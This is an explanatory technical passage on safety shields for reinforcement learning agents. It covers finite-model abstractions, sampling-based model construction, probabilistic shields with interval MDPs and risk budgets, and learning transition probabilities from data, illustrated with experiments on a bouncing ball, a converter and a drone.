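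The cart's "go" covers 0.6 m from any starting point, so *L* and *w* are both 0 and *r*′ equals *r*, which is 0.5 m. From the centre of cell 2, at 2.5 m, the cart moves to 3.1 m. The box runs from 2.6 to 3.6 m and touches cells 2 and 3, as in the table. If the cart's speed instead rose by 0.5 m/s for each metre along the track, and "go" lasted one second, *r*′ would be 0.5 · e^0.5, or 0.82 m, and the box would be wide enough to touch three cells.

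The box can be larger than the set of states the system really reaches, so this method may add spurious transitions, but it never omits a real one. Even a modest number of spurious transitions can make a task unsolvable on the model. In one example, Reissig and colleagues model a vehicle that patrols a maze, with two coordinates and a heading as its state. The model has about 91,000 cells, 49 commands and 37 million transitions. A small difference in heading leads to a larger difference in position the faster the vehicle drives, so they calculated a separate growth bound for each command. When they instead used a single bound large enough for every command, the number of transitions rose by only 16%, but the task no longer had a solution on the model.

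The maze model took only 2.25 seconds to build, whereas an earlier method needed 13,509 seconds for a similar problem on an older processor. But the formula requires smooth equations of motion, so it can't handle the instant when a bouncing ball reverses its velocity. For systems that combine jumps with continuous motion, determining exactly which cells can follow which is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can do it in every case. Other tools instead compute a set that encloses the reachable states, advancing it in many small time steps, which can be very slow.

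### Sampling successors

In 2023 Brorholt and colleagues proposed building the shield's model from simulations alone. They call this the "barbaric method", a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. Their program places *n* evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulates the action from every combination of these points, and records the cells where the simulations end. With two variables and four points per dimension, it runs 16 simulations for each cell and action. If the outcome is partly random, the program can sample the random quantity like another variable, or use its worst value, such as the bounce that loses the most speed.

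The method works for any system that can be simulated, including systems with jumps. However, the simulations may miss some transitions, so the result is an under-approximation. For the cart, two points per cell are enough. Carts that start at the two ends of cell 2 stop at 2.6 m and just short of 3.6 m, so the program finds both successors. If carts starting a metre apart could end up 2 m apart, the two simulations might finish in cells 1 and 3, and the table would omit cell 2 as a successor.

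Coshy, the 2025 tool, lets the simulator draw random outcomes itself and repeats each simulation as often as the user asks. The designer therefore doesn't need to identify every source of randomness, and the method also handles disturbances that have no worst value. But rare outcomes are easy to miss. With 16 points and ten repetitions, the program runs 160 simulations for each cell and action. If a gust strikes in one simulation out of a thousand, there is an 85% chance that none of those 160 includes it.

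### The bouncing-ball experiment

Brorholt and colleagues first measured how complete the sampled table was by drawing 100 million random states of the ball, simulating a random action from each, and checking whether the table contained the resulting transition. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, the table contained more than 99% of these transitions. Adding points raised this percentage more than shrinking the cells did.

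Even a 1% gap could mean about a dozen unlisted transitions in a two-minute run, because the player makes 1,200 decisions in that time. Most of them would do no harm, since a missing transition matters only if it leads out of the safe set. Testing whether the resulting shield works is a better check than measuring the gap.

To find out, Brorholt and colleagues had an agent that acted at random play a million games under each shield. They chose a random agent because a trained one might play safely on its own and rarely test the shield. For comparison, they built the same model with JuliaReach, a tool that computes sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state. In the table, cell size is a cell's width along both the height and velocity axes.

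| Method | Cell size | Setting | Time to build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 4 points | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 8 points | 4 min 2 s | no unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 16 points | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 2 points | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 4 points | 19 min | no unsafe run |
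| Sampling | 0.01 | 8 points | 27 min 21 s | no unsafe run |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 16 points | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | start state judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

One shield had an unsafe run, which shows that the missing transitions are a practical problem. With four points, the tests no longer detected the problem, and the extra points added only 24 seconds.

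JuliaReach, the guaranteed method, took about 130 times as long as sampling with four points on the same grid. The finer grid has 3.6 million cells and the player has two actions, so JuliaReach had to run 7.2 million computations, at roughly 20 milliseconds each. On the coarser grid, with cells of 0.02, it could not prove that any safe strategy existed, possibly because its enclosures were too large. The two methods produced nearly the same shield, though JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious.

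For the shields that passed, Brorholt and colleagues estimated with 99% confidence that the probability of a safe run was between 99.9999% and 100%. This is strong evidence about the simulated ball under a random player, but weaker evidence about a trained player, who might seek out situations that a random one hardly ever reaches. The result provides no evidence about a real ball, because the simulator used to test the shields also supplied their transitions. JuliaReach's guarantee has the same limit because it also depends on the equations being right.

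### When more samples remove the shield

Another of Brorholt and colleagues' test cases is a DC-DC converter, which turns an input of 10 volts into an output of 15 volts by switching between storing energy in a coil and releasing it. The output has to stay within half a volt of its target. In this case, using extra sample points left no shield at all, although one would expect them to make a shield safer and take some more computing time.

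| Cell size | Number of cells | 2 points per dimension | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 310,000 | no unsafe run | start state judged unsafe | start state judged unsafe |
| 0.02 | 1.7 million | no unsafe run | no unsafe run | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 7.0 million | no unsafe run | no unsafe run | no unsafe run |

On the coarsest grid, the shield built from two points passed its tests. With three points, the program found more transitions. Each added transition gives the environment another move in the safety game, so the safe set can only shrink. Here it shrank until it no longer contained the converter's starting state.

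The converter can make each added transition from somewhere in the cell, but it may not be able to make several in a row. The real converter begins each step exactly where the last one ended, while the model lets it begin anywhere in its current cell. With large cells, the model therefore lets the environment push the voltage a little further at every step, until it leaves the permitted band along a path that no real converter could follow.

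The two-point shield therefore existed only because two errors offset each other. The coarse cells made the model too pessimistic, and the sparse sampling made it too optimistic. A complete table on the same grid would contain all the transitions found with three points, so it would also have classified the start state as unsafe. The tests did not reveal this problem. A designer can detect it by adding sample points and checking whether a shield still exists, and can fix it by using smaller cells. With cells of 0.02, the shield existed and passed its tests at all three settings.

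### Marking unsafe cells, and what happens between decisions

The program must also mark every cell that touches the unsafe region. Reissig and colleagues check this geometrically, while Coshy checks only its sample points. If a cell is 1 m wide and has four points per dimension, the points are 33 cm apart, so Coshy could miss a 20 cm wide post between them.

Even with perfect marking, a violation between two decisions can go unnoticed, as with the cart that overshoots and rolls back. Brorholt and colleagues define a run as safe if the state meets the requirement at each decision. A ball moving at 13 m/s travels 1.3 m between decisions, or 130 cells on the finer grid. Smaller cells do not help, because the table records only where each step ends.

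How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. In the 2023 version of the game, the ball counts as dead when it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s. Each bounce at that speed lasts nearly 0.2 seconds, but the ball is within 1 cm of the ground for only about 0.02 seconds of it, so checks 0.1 seconds apart can easily miss the failure. A later check will find it, because the ball can never get back up to 4 m, where the player could hit it.

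A collision may leave no such trace in the model. The vehicle in the maze makes a decision every 0.3 seconds and can travel up to 0.32 units between decisions, while the model's cells are 0.2 units wide. A thin wall within one row of cells makes the whole row unsafe, but the vehicle could be in front of the row at one decision and behind it at the next. The finite model would then permit the vehicle to drive through the wall.

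Designers can close this gap in several ways:

- The simulation can watch for violations throughout each step and move the system to a permanent error state when one occurs. The 2025 version of the ball game has a special "Stop" state for a ball that has come to rest. This also makes the marking exact, since every cell belongs either to "Stop" or to normal play.
- Reissig and colleagues' proof of the growth bound covers every moment of the step, as well as its end. A program can therefore enclose the whole motion and reject an action if any part of the enclosure touches an obstacle.
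- The designer can widen the unsafe region, as with the overshooting cart. Half the greatest distance that the system can travel in one step is enough, because at any moment between two checks the system is at most that far from where it was at the nearer check. The margin would be 65 cm for a ball at 13 m/s, and 0.16 units for the vehicle.

Making decisions more often also shrinks the gap, but shorter steps are only useful with smaller cells, which require more computation. Suppose the cart's "go" covered 6 cm instead of 60 cm. From cell 2 it could still lead to cell 2 or cell 3, so the shield would still block "go" everywhere in cell 2, even though a cart at 2.9 m could now take another step safely.

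### How the number of cells grows

A grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables, a million for three and 100 million for four. A drone's position, orientation and their rates of change make twelve variables, which would give 10^24 cells. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2^*k*, where *k* is the number of variables. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, this halving increased the ball's model from 900,000 to 3.6 million cells and the model for the cruise control task from 190,000 to 1.5 million. The number of simulations per cell also grows with the number of variables, because sampling *n* points per dimension requires *n*^*k* simulations.

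Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) objected in general to shields that rely on finite models in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that finite abstractions of complex continuous systems are typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse, and that automated tools often take hours even for simple systems with four variables.

The first half of the objection fits the later experiments. On the coarsest grids that Brorholt and colleagues tried for cruise control and for an industrial oil pump, the program classified the start state as unsafe, as it did for the converter with three points. But in all these cases, a finer grid worked and was still small enough to compute.

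The objection about computing time was too strong for small systems. Reissig and colleagues had already modelled the landing of a DC-9 airliner with three variables (speed, flight path angle and altitude), allowing for disturbances in thrust and errors in measurement. The model had 9.3 million cells and 9.4 billion transitions, and took 11 minutes to build. But adding a fourth variable, also divided into 210 intervals, would raise the number of transitions to about 2 trillion. Faster programs make room for only one or two more variables, and Reissig and colleagues expected the computational effort to keep growing rapidly with the number of variables.

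Some theory now supports this expectation. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats a finite model as a lossy compression of the system's trajectories and derives a lower limit on its average error for a given number of cells. It starts from an inequality in which the mean squared error with *N* cells and *n* variables is at least proportional to *N*^(−2/*n*). Once a model is close to the limit, halving its typical error therefore takes about 2^*n* times as many cells, whatever shape the cells have.

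The limit also depends on how complicated the motion is. One of their examples is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole part. The starting points fill a line of length 1, but the cells have to cover the three-step trajectories, which form four segments with a total length of √21, or about 4.6, when plotted as points in a cube.

The result does not directly limit the size of a shield, because it concerns systems without actions and measures the average error over all trajectories, whereas a shield needs precision mainly near danger. A shield's model could therefore use small cells in some places and large ones in others. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) studies such models as a response to the growth of model size with dimension.

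### Ways around the growth

Some recent methods simplify the system before dividing it into cells. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents this as a standard step for systems with many variables, in which the designer constructs a continuous model with fewer variables and builds the finite model from that. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to a class of mechanical systems. Its finite model describes the centre of a moving zone, which follows much simpler equations than the machine, and the specification allows for the zone's radius. The proof depends on a second controller that keeps the machine inside the zone. This approach suits a planner better than a shield, because an agent that commands the motors directly is not choosing actions for the simplified system.

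*CSymPlan* (2026) also uses a finite model to plan the motion of robot arms with many joints. The model is an over-approximation, linked to the real arm by a feedback refinement relation.

Another option is to avoid building most of the table. Cano and colleagues start with the rule about positions, then add the speed limit, then the acceleration limit, and so on. At each stage, they discard every history that failed the previous stage. On a grid of 541 by 121 positions, this removed about 90% of the candidate histories, and the program finished in 24 seconds, while a version without the pruning ran past the one-minute limit. The benefit depends on the rules. In a variant with a faster car and looser limits, the early stages removed nothing, and every method ran out of time. Cano and colleagues prove that the pruning leaves the final shield unchanged, so it does not make the shield less permissive.

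Coshy reduces the storage a shield needs, which matters if it has to run on a small device. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger boxes and stores the result as a decision tree. The tree permits exactly the same actions as the original table. But Coshy must compute the full grid before it can merge cells, so merging doesn't make the model easier to build.

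Zhu and colleagues describe the safe set with one formula instead of a list of grid cells. They train a neural network as the agent, then fit a much simpler program to its behaviour. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the program multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87, and adds the results to get the control signal. A solver then looks for a polynomial *E* that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the simple program is in control. If it finds one, the region where *E* ≤ 0 is the safe set. At run time, the shield predicts the next state and lets the network act if that state lies in the region. Otherwise the simple program takes over.

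This worked on systems with up to 18 variables, and the slowest case, a platoon of eight cars, took about 20 minutes. In a stricter version of the pendulum task, the network alone failed in 60 of 1,000 runs, and the shield prevented all the failures. But the solver can only find polynomials of the degree the user allows. For the pendulum, it found none of degree 2 within two hours, and for the platoon it ran out of time at degree 8. The safe region also includes only states from which one simple program stays safe, so the shield can be more conservative than necessary. In the 18-variable example, about a quarter of its interventions blocked safe decisions.

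*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the rules and the relevant dynamics directly as formulas over real numbers. Before deployment, a solver checks that every situation leaves at least one permitted action. When the agent proposes a forbidden action, the shield can replace it with the closest permitted one from a continuous range, rather than choosing from a finite list. The check is guaranteed to finish only for a class of formulas in which the current state and action fully determine the next values that the rules refer to. A rule such as "do not return to the same place within a set number of steps" fits this class only after the designer divides the space into finitely many regions.

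## How are random disturbances and acceptable risk represented?

The finite models described so far list what can happen, but not how likely it is. This works when disturbances have a known limit, but many have none. Suppose the cart's "go" covers 0.6 m on average, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2 m. A normal distribution has no largest value, so an over-approximation would have to list cell 3 as a possible result of "go" from every cell. The shield would then block "go" even in cell 0, where the chance of ending up in the forbidden stretch is at most about one in a trillion.

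A shield that uses the transition probabilities of an MDP can permit moves like this one and still keep the risk low. But the probabilities vary from point to point within a cell, so the designer needs a way to describe the cell as a whole. The designer also has to decide how much risk the agent may take.

Guarantees of this kind usually cover a fixed number of steps. If every action had a normally distributed error, the system would eventually leave any bounded safe region. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) point out in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that the probability of staying safe forever would then be zero. The cart avoids this only because its "stay" action has no error.

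### One representative point per cell

The simplest method treats every state in a cell as if it were one chosen point, such as the midpoint. Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, describe a tool that automates this:

1. Divide the permitted region into cells.
2. Choose a representative point in each cell.
3. For each action, calculate the probability of moving from that point into each of the cells.
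4. Add one extra state for everything outside the permitted region, which the system can never leave.

The result is an ordinary finite MDP. Write R_k(c) for the lowest achievable probability of failing within *k* steps from cell *c*. It is always 1 for the unsafe state and R_0 is 0 for every other cell. The remaining values follow from a Bellman recursion, which works backwards from the end of the run:

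R_k(c) = min over actions a of Σ P(c, a, c′) · R_{k−1}(c′),

where the sum runs over all possible next cells c′.

This gives a poor estimate on the cart's original grid. From the midpoint of cell 2, at 2.5 m, "go" has a 69% probability of ending in the forbidden stretch, so the model uses 69% for the whole cell. The true probability is 7% for a cart at 2.1 m and more than 99% for one at 2.9 m. Smaller cells reduce the discrepancy, but the designer needs to know how small they must be.

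*Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (Soudjani and Abate, 2015) reports that older numerical schemes for random systems came with proofs that their answers converge to the correct one as the grid cells shrink, but gave no figure for the error on any particular grid. A shield needs that figure because it runs on a particular grid.

### How the error adds up

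Let δ be the largest distance between two points in the same cell, and let κ be a limit on how much the risk can change per metre of starting position. Suppose the system is somewhere in a cell with *k* steps left. The model's estimate can be wrong for two reasons:

- It starts from the representative point instead of the real position. This changes the risk by at most κδ.
- It relies on the model's own estimates of the risk after the next step, which contain whatever error has built up over the other *k* − 1 steps. Averaging these estimates cannot make their largest error any larger.

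Each step therefore adds at most κδ, and over *N* steps

|true risk − model's risk| ≤ N · κ · δ.

Soudjani and colleagues calculate κ by multiplying the volume of the state space by the maximum rate at which the probability density of the next state changes with the starting state. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, their tool also divides this range into cells. The per-step error then doubles and includes a similar term for the actions.

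If κ is 0.5 per metre, the cells are 1 cm wide and the run lasts 20 steps, the error is at most 0.5 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A computed risk of 2% could then mean a real risk as high as 12%. With this error bound, the model cannot be used to certify a risk below 10%, even when the computed risk is zero. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires cells a tenth as wide, which means 10,000 times as many cells when there are four variables.

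Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, calculated how many grid cells this requires for a linear system with four variables, each confined between −1 and 1. For an error of 0.2 over ten steps, the standard bound required 290,000 intervals per variable, or about 7 × 10^21 cells. Each variable in the system depends only on itself and one neighbour, so they could store a separate table for each variable and derive a tighter error bound. This reduced the requirement to 8,500 intervals per variable, though the tables would still hold 1.8 trillion numbers.

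The bound is this demanding partly because it applies the steepest change in the density to the entire state space. FAUST² can also calculate the error cell by cell. It starts with a coarse grid and divides only the cells with the largest errors until the total error falls below the user's limit. This yields a smaller model but usually takes longer to compute.

### Storing the lowest and highest probability

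An interval MDP includes the discretisation error in the model, so the designer doesn't need to add an error term afterwards. For each cell, action and next cell, it stores the lowest and highest transition probability over all starting points in the cell. Under the action "go", the probability of moving from cell 2 to cell 3 ranges from 2% for a cart at 2 m to 99.9% for a cart just short of 3 m. The designer can calculate these intervals from the equations of motion, or estimate them from samples if the exact distribution is unknown.

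The recursion then assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Let Γ(c, a) be the set of all distributions over next cells that respect the intervals and add up to 1. The upper bound on the risk is

U_k(c) = min over actions a, max over p in Γ(c, a), of Σ p(c′) · U_{k−1}(c′),

with the same starting values as before. This is the safety game again, except that the environment picks a distribution instead of a next state.

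The inner maximum is easy to compute. The program gives every possible next cell its lowest probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous cells first, up to each cell's highest value. For example, if an action can lead to cell A, cell B or the unsafe state, the unsafe state receives the remaining probability first.

| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
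|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The worst-case risk is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.09. Assigning the remainder to the safest cells first gives the best-case risk, 0.01. For a fixed strategy, repeating both calculations over the whole run gives upper and lower bounds on the true risk.

The upper bound is valid for the same reason that an over-approximation supports a safety proof. Wherever the system is in its cell, its true distribution over next cells belongs to Γ(c, a), so the maximum is at least as high as the true risk. The lower bound helps explain a high upper bound. If the upper bound is 30%, the strategy is dangerous when the lower bound is 25%, but the cells may be too large when it is 0.1%.

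Laurenti and Lahijanian tested the method on a point that moves along a line by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The point starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The true probability of success is 98.8%. The interval model guaranteed a probability of at least 75.1% with cells 0.1 wide, and at least 97.5% with cells 0.02 wide.

On the finer grid, which has only 100 cells, the representative-point formula is useless. For this system κ is about 48, so the error bound is 48 × 0.02 × 10, or about 9.6, while a probability can never exceed 1. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that representative-point error bounds generally grow linearly with time and are usually looser than interval bounds. They also prove that as the cells of a uniform grid shrink, the interval bound approaches the lowest achievable risk and the resulting strategy approaches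 the safest one.

They compared these results with stochastic barrier functions, a probabilistic counterpart of the polynomials that Zhu and colleagues use. A barrier function is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most β per step, the risk over *N* steps is at most its starting value plus *N*β. No grid is necessary, but β has to bound the expected increase at every point in the safe region. Even with a polynomial of degree 16, the method guaranteed only an 83.9% probability of staying safe.

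### Ruling out impossible combinations

An interval MDP can still be too pessimistic because it bounds the probability of each next cell separately. Some combinations of these probabilities satisfy every interval even though no starting point produces them.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells and a disturbance whose range is divided into five equally likely parts. Whenever the disturbance falls in the top part, the system lands in cell 5 or cell 6, so the two together have a probability of at least 20%. But the system isn't certain to land in either particular cell, so the lower bound on each cell's probability is 0. The interval MDP therefore allows a distribution in which the system never enters either cell. If these were the only safe cells, the worst-case risk under the interval MDP would be 100%, when the true risk is at most 80%.

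Multi-interval MDPs add limits on the probability of reaching groups of cells, such as at least a 20% chance of reaching cell 5 or cell 6. The groups can overlap and have any shape. The extra limits tighten the bounds, but the quick method of assigning probabilities no longer works, so the program has to solve a linear optimisation problem for each cell and action.

Gracia and Lahijanian propose a second model that avoids this drawback. It keeps the parts of the disturbance separate. For each part, the program computes the set of cells the system might enter and takes the most dangerous cell as the worst case. The risk of an action is the average of these worst cases, weighted by the probability of each part. They prove that this set-valued model is at least as tight as any multi-interval model built from the same cells and parts. The model also works well with the methods for computing guaranteed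 successors, since each part of the disturbance can have known bounds even when describing the whole disturbance requires probabilities.

### Judging an action against the safest one

The shield needs a rule for deciding which actions to allow based on the risks the model supplies. Such rules usually start from the risk of an action, which is the probability of failure if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

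Earlier probabilistic shields compared this figure with the risk of the safest action in the same state. For example, a shield might permit any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, because the safest action is always permitted. But the shield permits the safest action even if that action fails 90% of the time.

The rule also fails in less desperate situations. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes an MDP in which the agent passes two optional hazards and then one it cannot avoid, each with a 10% chance of failure. The safest strategy has a 10% risk. Taking one optional hazard raises this to 19%, which is less than twice the minimum, so the shield permits it. At the second hazard, the shield makes the same comparison and again permits the risk. An agent that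 takes both has a 27.1% chance of failure. With ten optional hazards, an agent that took them all would have a 69% chance of failure.

When the safest action has zero risk, a shield that allows only actions within a fixed multiple of the minimum risk blocks every action with any risk, because any multiple of zero is zero. A variant permits actions whose risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount, but it too limits only the extra risk of each choice, not the total.

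### A fixed limit at every step

A shield can instead apply the same limit everywhere, for example by permitting only actions with a risk of at most 1%. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove what this achieves for an agent that always knows its true state. If the limit is L, the agent starts in a state with a permitted action, and it never reaches a stuck state, then

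probability of failure within n steps ≤ 1 − (1 − L)^n.

Each permitted action has a chance of at least 1 − L of keeping the system in a state from which it can continue. The proof multiplies these bounds to show that the chance of getting through *n* steps is at least (1 − L)^n.

With a limit of 1% per step, the bound on total risk over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To guarantee a total risk of at most 1% over the same run, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.01% per step.

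No better bound exists for this rule. Suppose a drone can hover without risk or take a shortcut that causes a crash 1% of the time. The shield permits the shortcut because the drone could hover forever afterwards. But at the next step the drone can take the shortcut again, and the shield permits it for the same reason. Over 100 attempts, the probability of a crash is about 63%. Looking further ahead doesn't help in this case, because the shield always evaluates the present risk as if it were the last. Scarbro and colleagues note that a longer lookahead may still improve safety in other systems.

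The theorem's condition about stuck states is a serious restriction because a fixed risk limit, unlike the most permissive strategy, can permit actions that lead to such states. Suppose an action leads to a harmless state 2% of the time and otherwise to a state where even the safest option has a risk of 1.01%. The action's overall risk is 0.98 × 1.01%, or 0.99%, so a shield with a 1% limit permits it. In 98% of cases, the agent then has no permitted action.

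Scarbro and colleagues show that the probability of getting stuck can come arbitrarily close to 1. They suggest ending autonomous operation when the system gets stuck, which is reasonable for a vehicle that can stop or a machine with an operator on hand. For an aircraft in flight, ending autonomous operation carries its own risk, which the theorem does not cover. Before deployment, designers can check how often the system would get stuck and adjust the limit or the lookahead.

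### When acceptable choices add up to certain failure

A shield that limits the total risk over a whole run faces a difficulty that does not arise when the permitted risk is zero. Heck and colleagues demonstrate it with a five-state MDP. In a drone version of their example, wind carries the drone east or west with equal probability. On each side, the drone can take a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The specification allows a total risk of 50%.

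A drone that takes the shortcut on only one side, east or west, crashes half the time, which is acceptable, but one that takes it on both sides always crashes.

If the drone is on the east side and chooses the shortcut, the shield cannot tell what the drone would have done in the west. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a drone that would have been safe in the west and so meets the specification. If it permits the shortcut, it has to block the western shortcut, which interferes with a drone that takes only that one. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every safe strategy.

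This differs from the zero-risk case, in which the most permissive strategy does both. In that case, whether an action is safe doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other situations. When the limit is positive, the shield has to divide a fixed amount of risk among possible situations, only one of which will occur.

### Giving the run a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this division explicit. Each state carries a "safety level", which is the risk the agent may still take from there. The run starts with the level set to the overall limit. Along with each action, the agent has to assign a level to every possible next state, under two conditions:

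- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level.
- No level may be lower than the minimum risk achievable from that state.

In the drone example, the run starts with a level of 0.5. Before the wind blows, the agent has to choose levels for east and west that average at most 0.5. A guaranteed crash requires a level of 1, so to be able to take the eastern shortcut, the agent has to assign 1 to the east and 0 to the west. If the wind then carries it west, it can't take the shortcut there.

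The total risk stays within the limit. An unsafe state has a minimum risk of 1, so its level must be 1. The average level never rises during the run. If the agent failed with a probability above 0.5, the average level would also exceed 0.5, which the first condition rules out. This holds for runs of any length. The agent cannot get stuck because its level always covers the safest action.

This last point depends on computing the minimum risks correctly. The usual recursion starts below the true value and rises towards it, so a program that stops early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that return a guaranteed upper bound. They also prove that the best strategy under the shield performs nearly as well as the best safe strategy, and that the gap shrinks as the upper bound gets tighter.

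Their result does not contradict the impossibility proof, because their shield has more information. The agent announces in advance how it will divide the risk, whereas Heck and colleagues consider shields that see only the choices along the current run. The agent must therefore learn to choose risk levels as well as actions, so a designer can't simply attach this shield to an agent that has already been trained.

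For agents that announce nothing, Heck and colleagues propose shields that track accumulated risk. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not occur. It adds up the extra risk along the actual run and intervenes when the total exceeds the limit. This shield never interferes with a safe strategy, but it permits both shortcuts in the drone example. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in the situations that did not occur, so it permits a risk only after the agent has been careful enough to offset it. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but it blocks both shortcuts.

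A third design lies between these extremes. It starts by permitting only the safest actions, then checks the agent's other choices one at a time, together with the history that led to each. It permits a choice only if the most dangerous combination of permitted actions, including the new one, still meets the limit. In the drone example, it would permit whichever shortcut came up first and reject the other.

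This shield can learn during a run, but it must wait until the run ends to add new permissions. If it added them immediately, a drone that drifted east would unlock the eastern shortcut, and one that drifted west would unlock the western shortcut. Each decision would look acceptable from the same starting point, but the drone would crash either way.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four small tasks. The table shows the results under a total risk limit of 20% for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety. The relative shield is the variant that permits a fixed amount of extra risk. The percentage of permitted choices is how often each shield left the agent's decision unchanged.

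| Task | Failures without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Relative shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0% failures, 2% permitted | 12.5% failures, 74% permitted | 12.5% failures, 94% permitted |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% failures, 77% permitted | 47.9% failures, all permitted | 6.2% failures, 87% permitted |
| Drone, smaller grid | 24.0% | 0% failures, 21% permitted | 24.0% failures, all permitted | 16.0% failures, 54% permitted |
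| Drone, larger grid | 91.2% | 0% failures, 16% permitted | 13.9% failures, 92% permitted | 19.7% failures, 73% permitted |

The relative shield had no effect in two of the four tasks, and the agent exceeded the limit in both. On the larger drone grid, the relative shield had fewer failures and interventions than the online shield, but nothing guaranteed this. In the corridor, the zero-risk shield overruled 98% of the agent's choices, even though the agent met the 20% limit without a shield.

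To maintain its guarantee, the online shield has to store the histories it has approved. In these tasks it never needed more than 500 MB of memory and could still check at least 700 choices per second. Its permissions also depend on the order in which choices come up, so approving an unimportant risk early can leave too little allowed risk for a valuable one later.

These budget methods treat the MDP's probabilities as exact. If the MDP is built from representative points, the discretisation error adds to the budget, so a 5% budget on a model with an error of 0.1 guarantees only that the total risk stays within 15%. With an interval MDP, the shield can avoid this extra term by requiring the average of the new levels to stay within the current level for every distribution that the intervals allow. The real distribution is one of them, so the total risk stays within 5%, although wide intervals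 will leave the agent with fewer permitted actions.

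## How is the finite model learned when the dynamics are unknown?

Interval MDPs and risk budgets both need transition probabilities, which so far have come from equations of motion or a simulator. A designer who has only records of the system's past behavior must estimate the probabilities from them. The shield must then also allow for events missing from the records.

### Why counting transitions is not enough

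The obvious way to learn an MDP is to count transitions. If an agent tried an action *n* times in a state and *k* of those trials led to a particular next state, the frequency estimate of that transition's probability is *k*/*n*.

Suppose the delivery drone flies north from square 4A 100 times without hitting the building. The crash probability estimated from those frequencies is then zero, and a shield that relies on it treats a crash as impossible. But if the real probability were 2% per flight, the drone would still have a 13% chance of completing 100 flights without a crash.

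In a large model, some actions will almost certainly look safer than they are by chance. Suppose 1,000 state-action pairs each have a real risk of 2%, and a shield permits any action with an estimated risk of at most 1%. After 100 trials of each pair, about 400 pairs would have produced at most one crash, and the shield would permit all of them. Overestimating the risk of other actions does not make up for this, since it only leads the shield to block them.

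### An interval for each transition

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a robust MDP, which gives each state and action a set of possible distributions over next states. They build these sets from Clopper-Pearson intervals, so the result is an interval MDP. If *k* of *n* trials led to a given next state, the limits on its probability are

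lower = B⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper = B⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has probability *q*. The lower limit is 0 if *k* is 0, and the upper limit is 1 if *k* equals *n*. If many people collected data and computed intervals in this way, at most a fraction τ of them would get an interval that misses the true probability.

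The formula becomes simple when there have been no crashes. The upper limit is the crash probability *p* at which a clean record would have a chance of only τ/2. This means that (1 − p)^n = τ/2, so

p = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n).

For 100 clean flights and 95% confidence (τ = 0.05), the upper limit is 3.6%. Five crashes in 100 flights would give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%.

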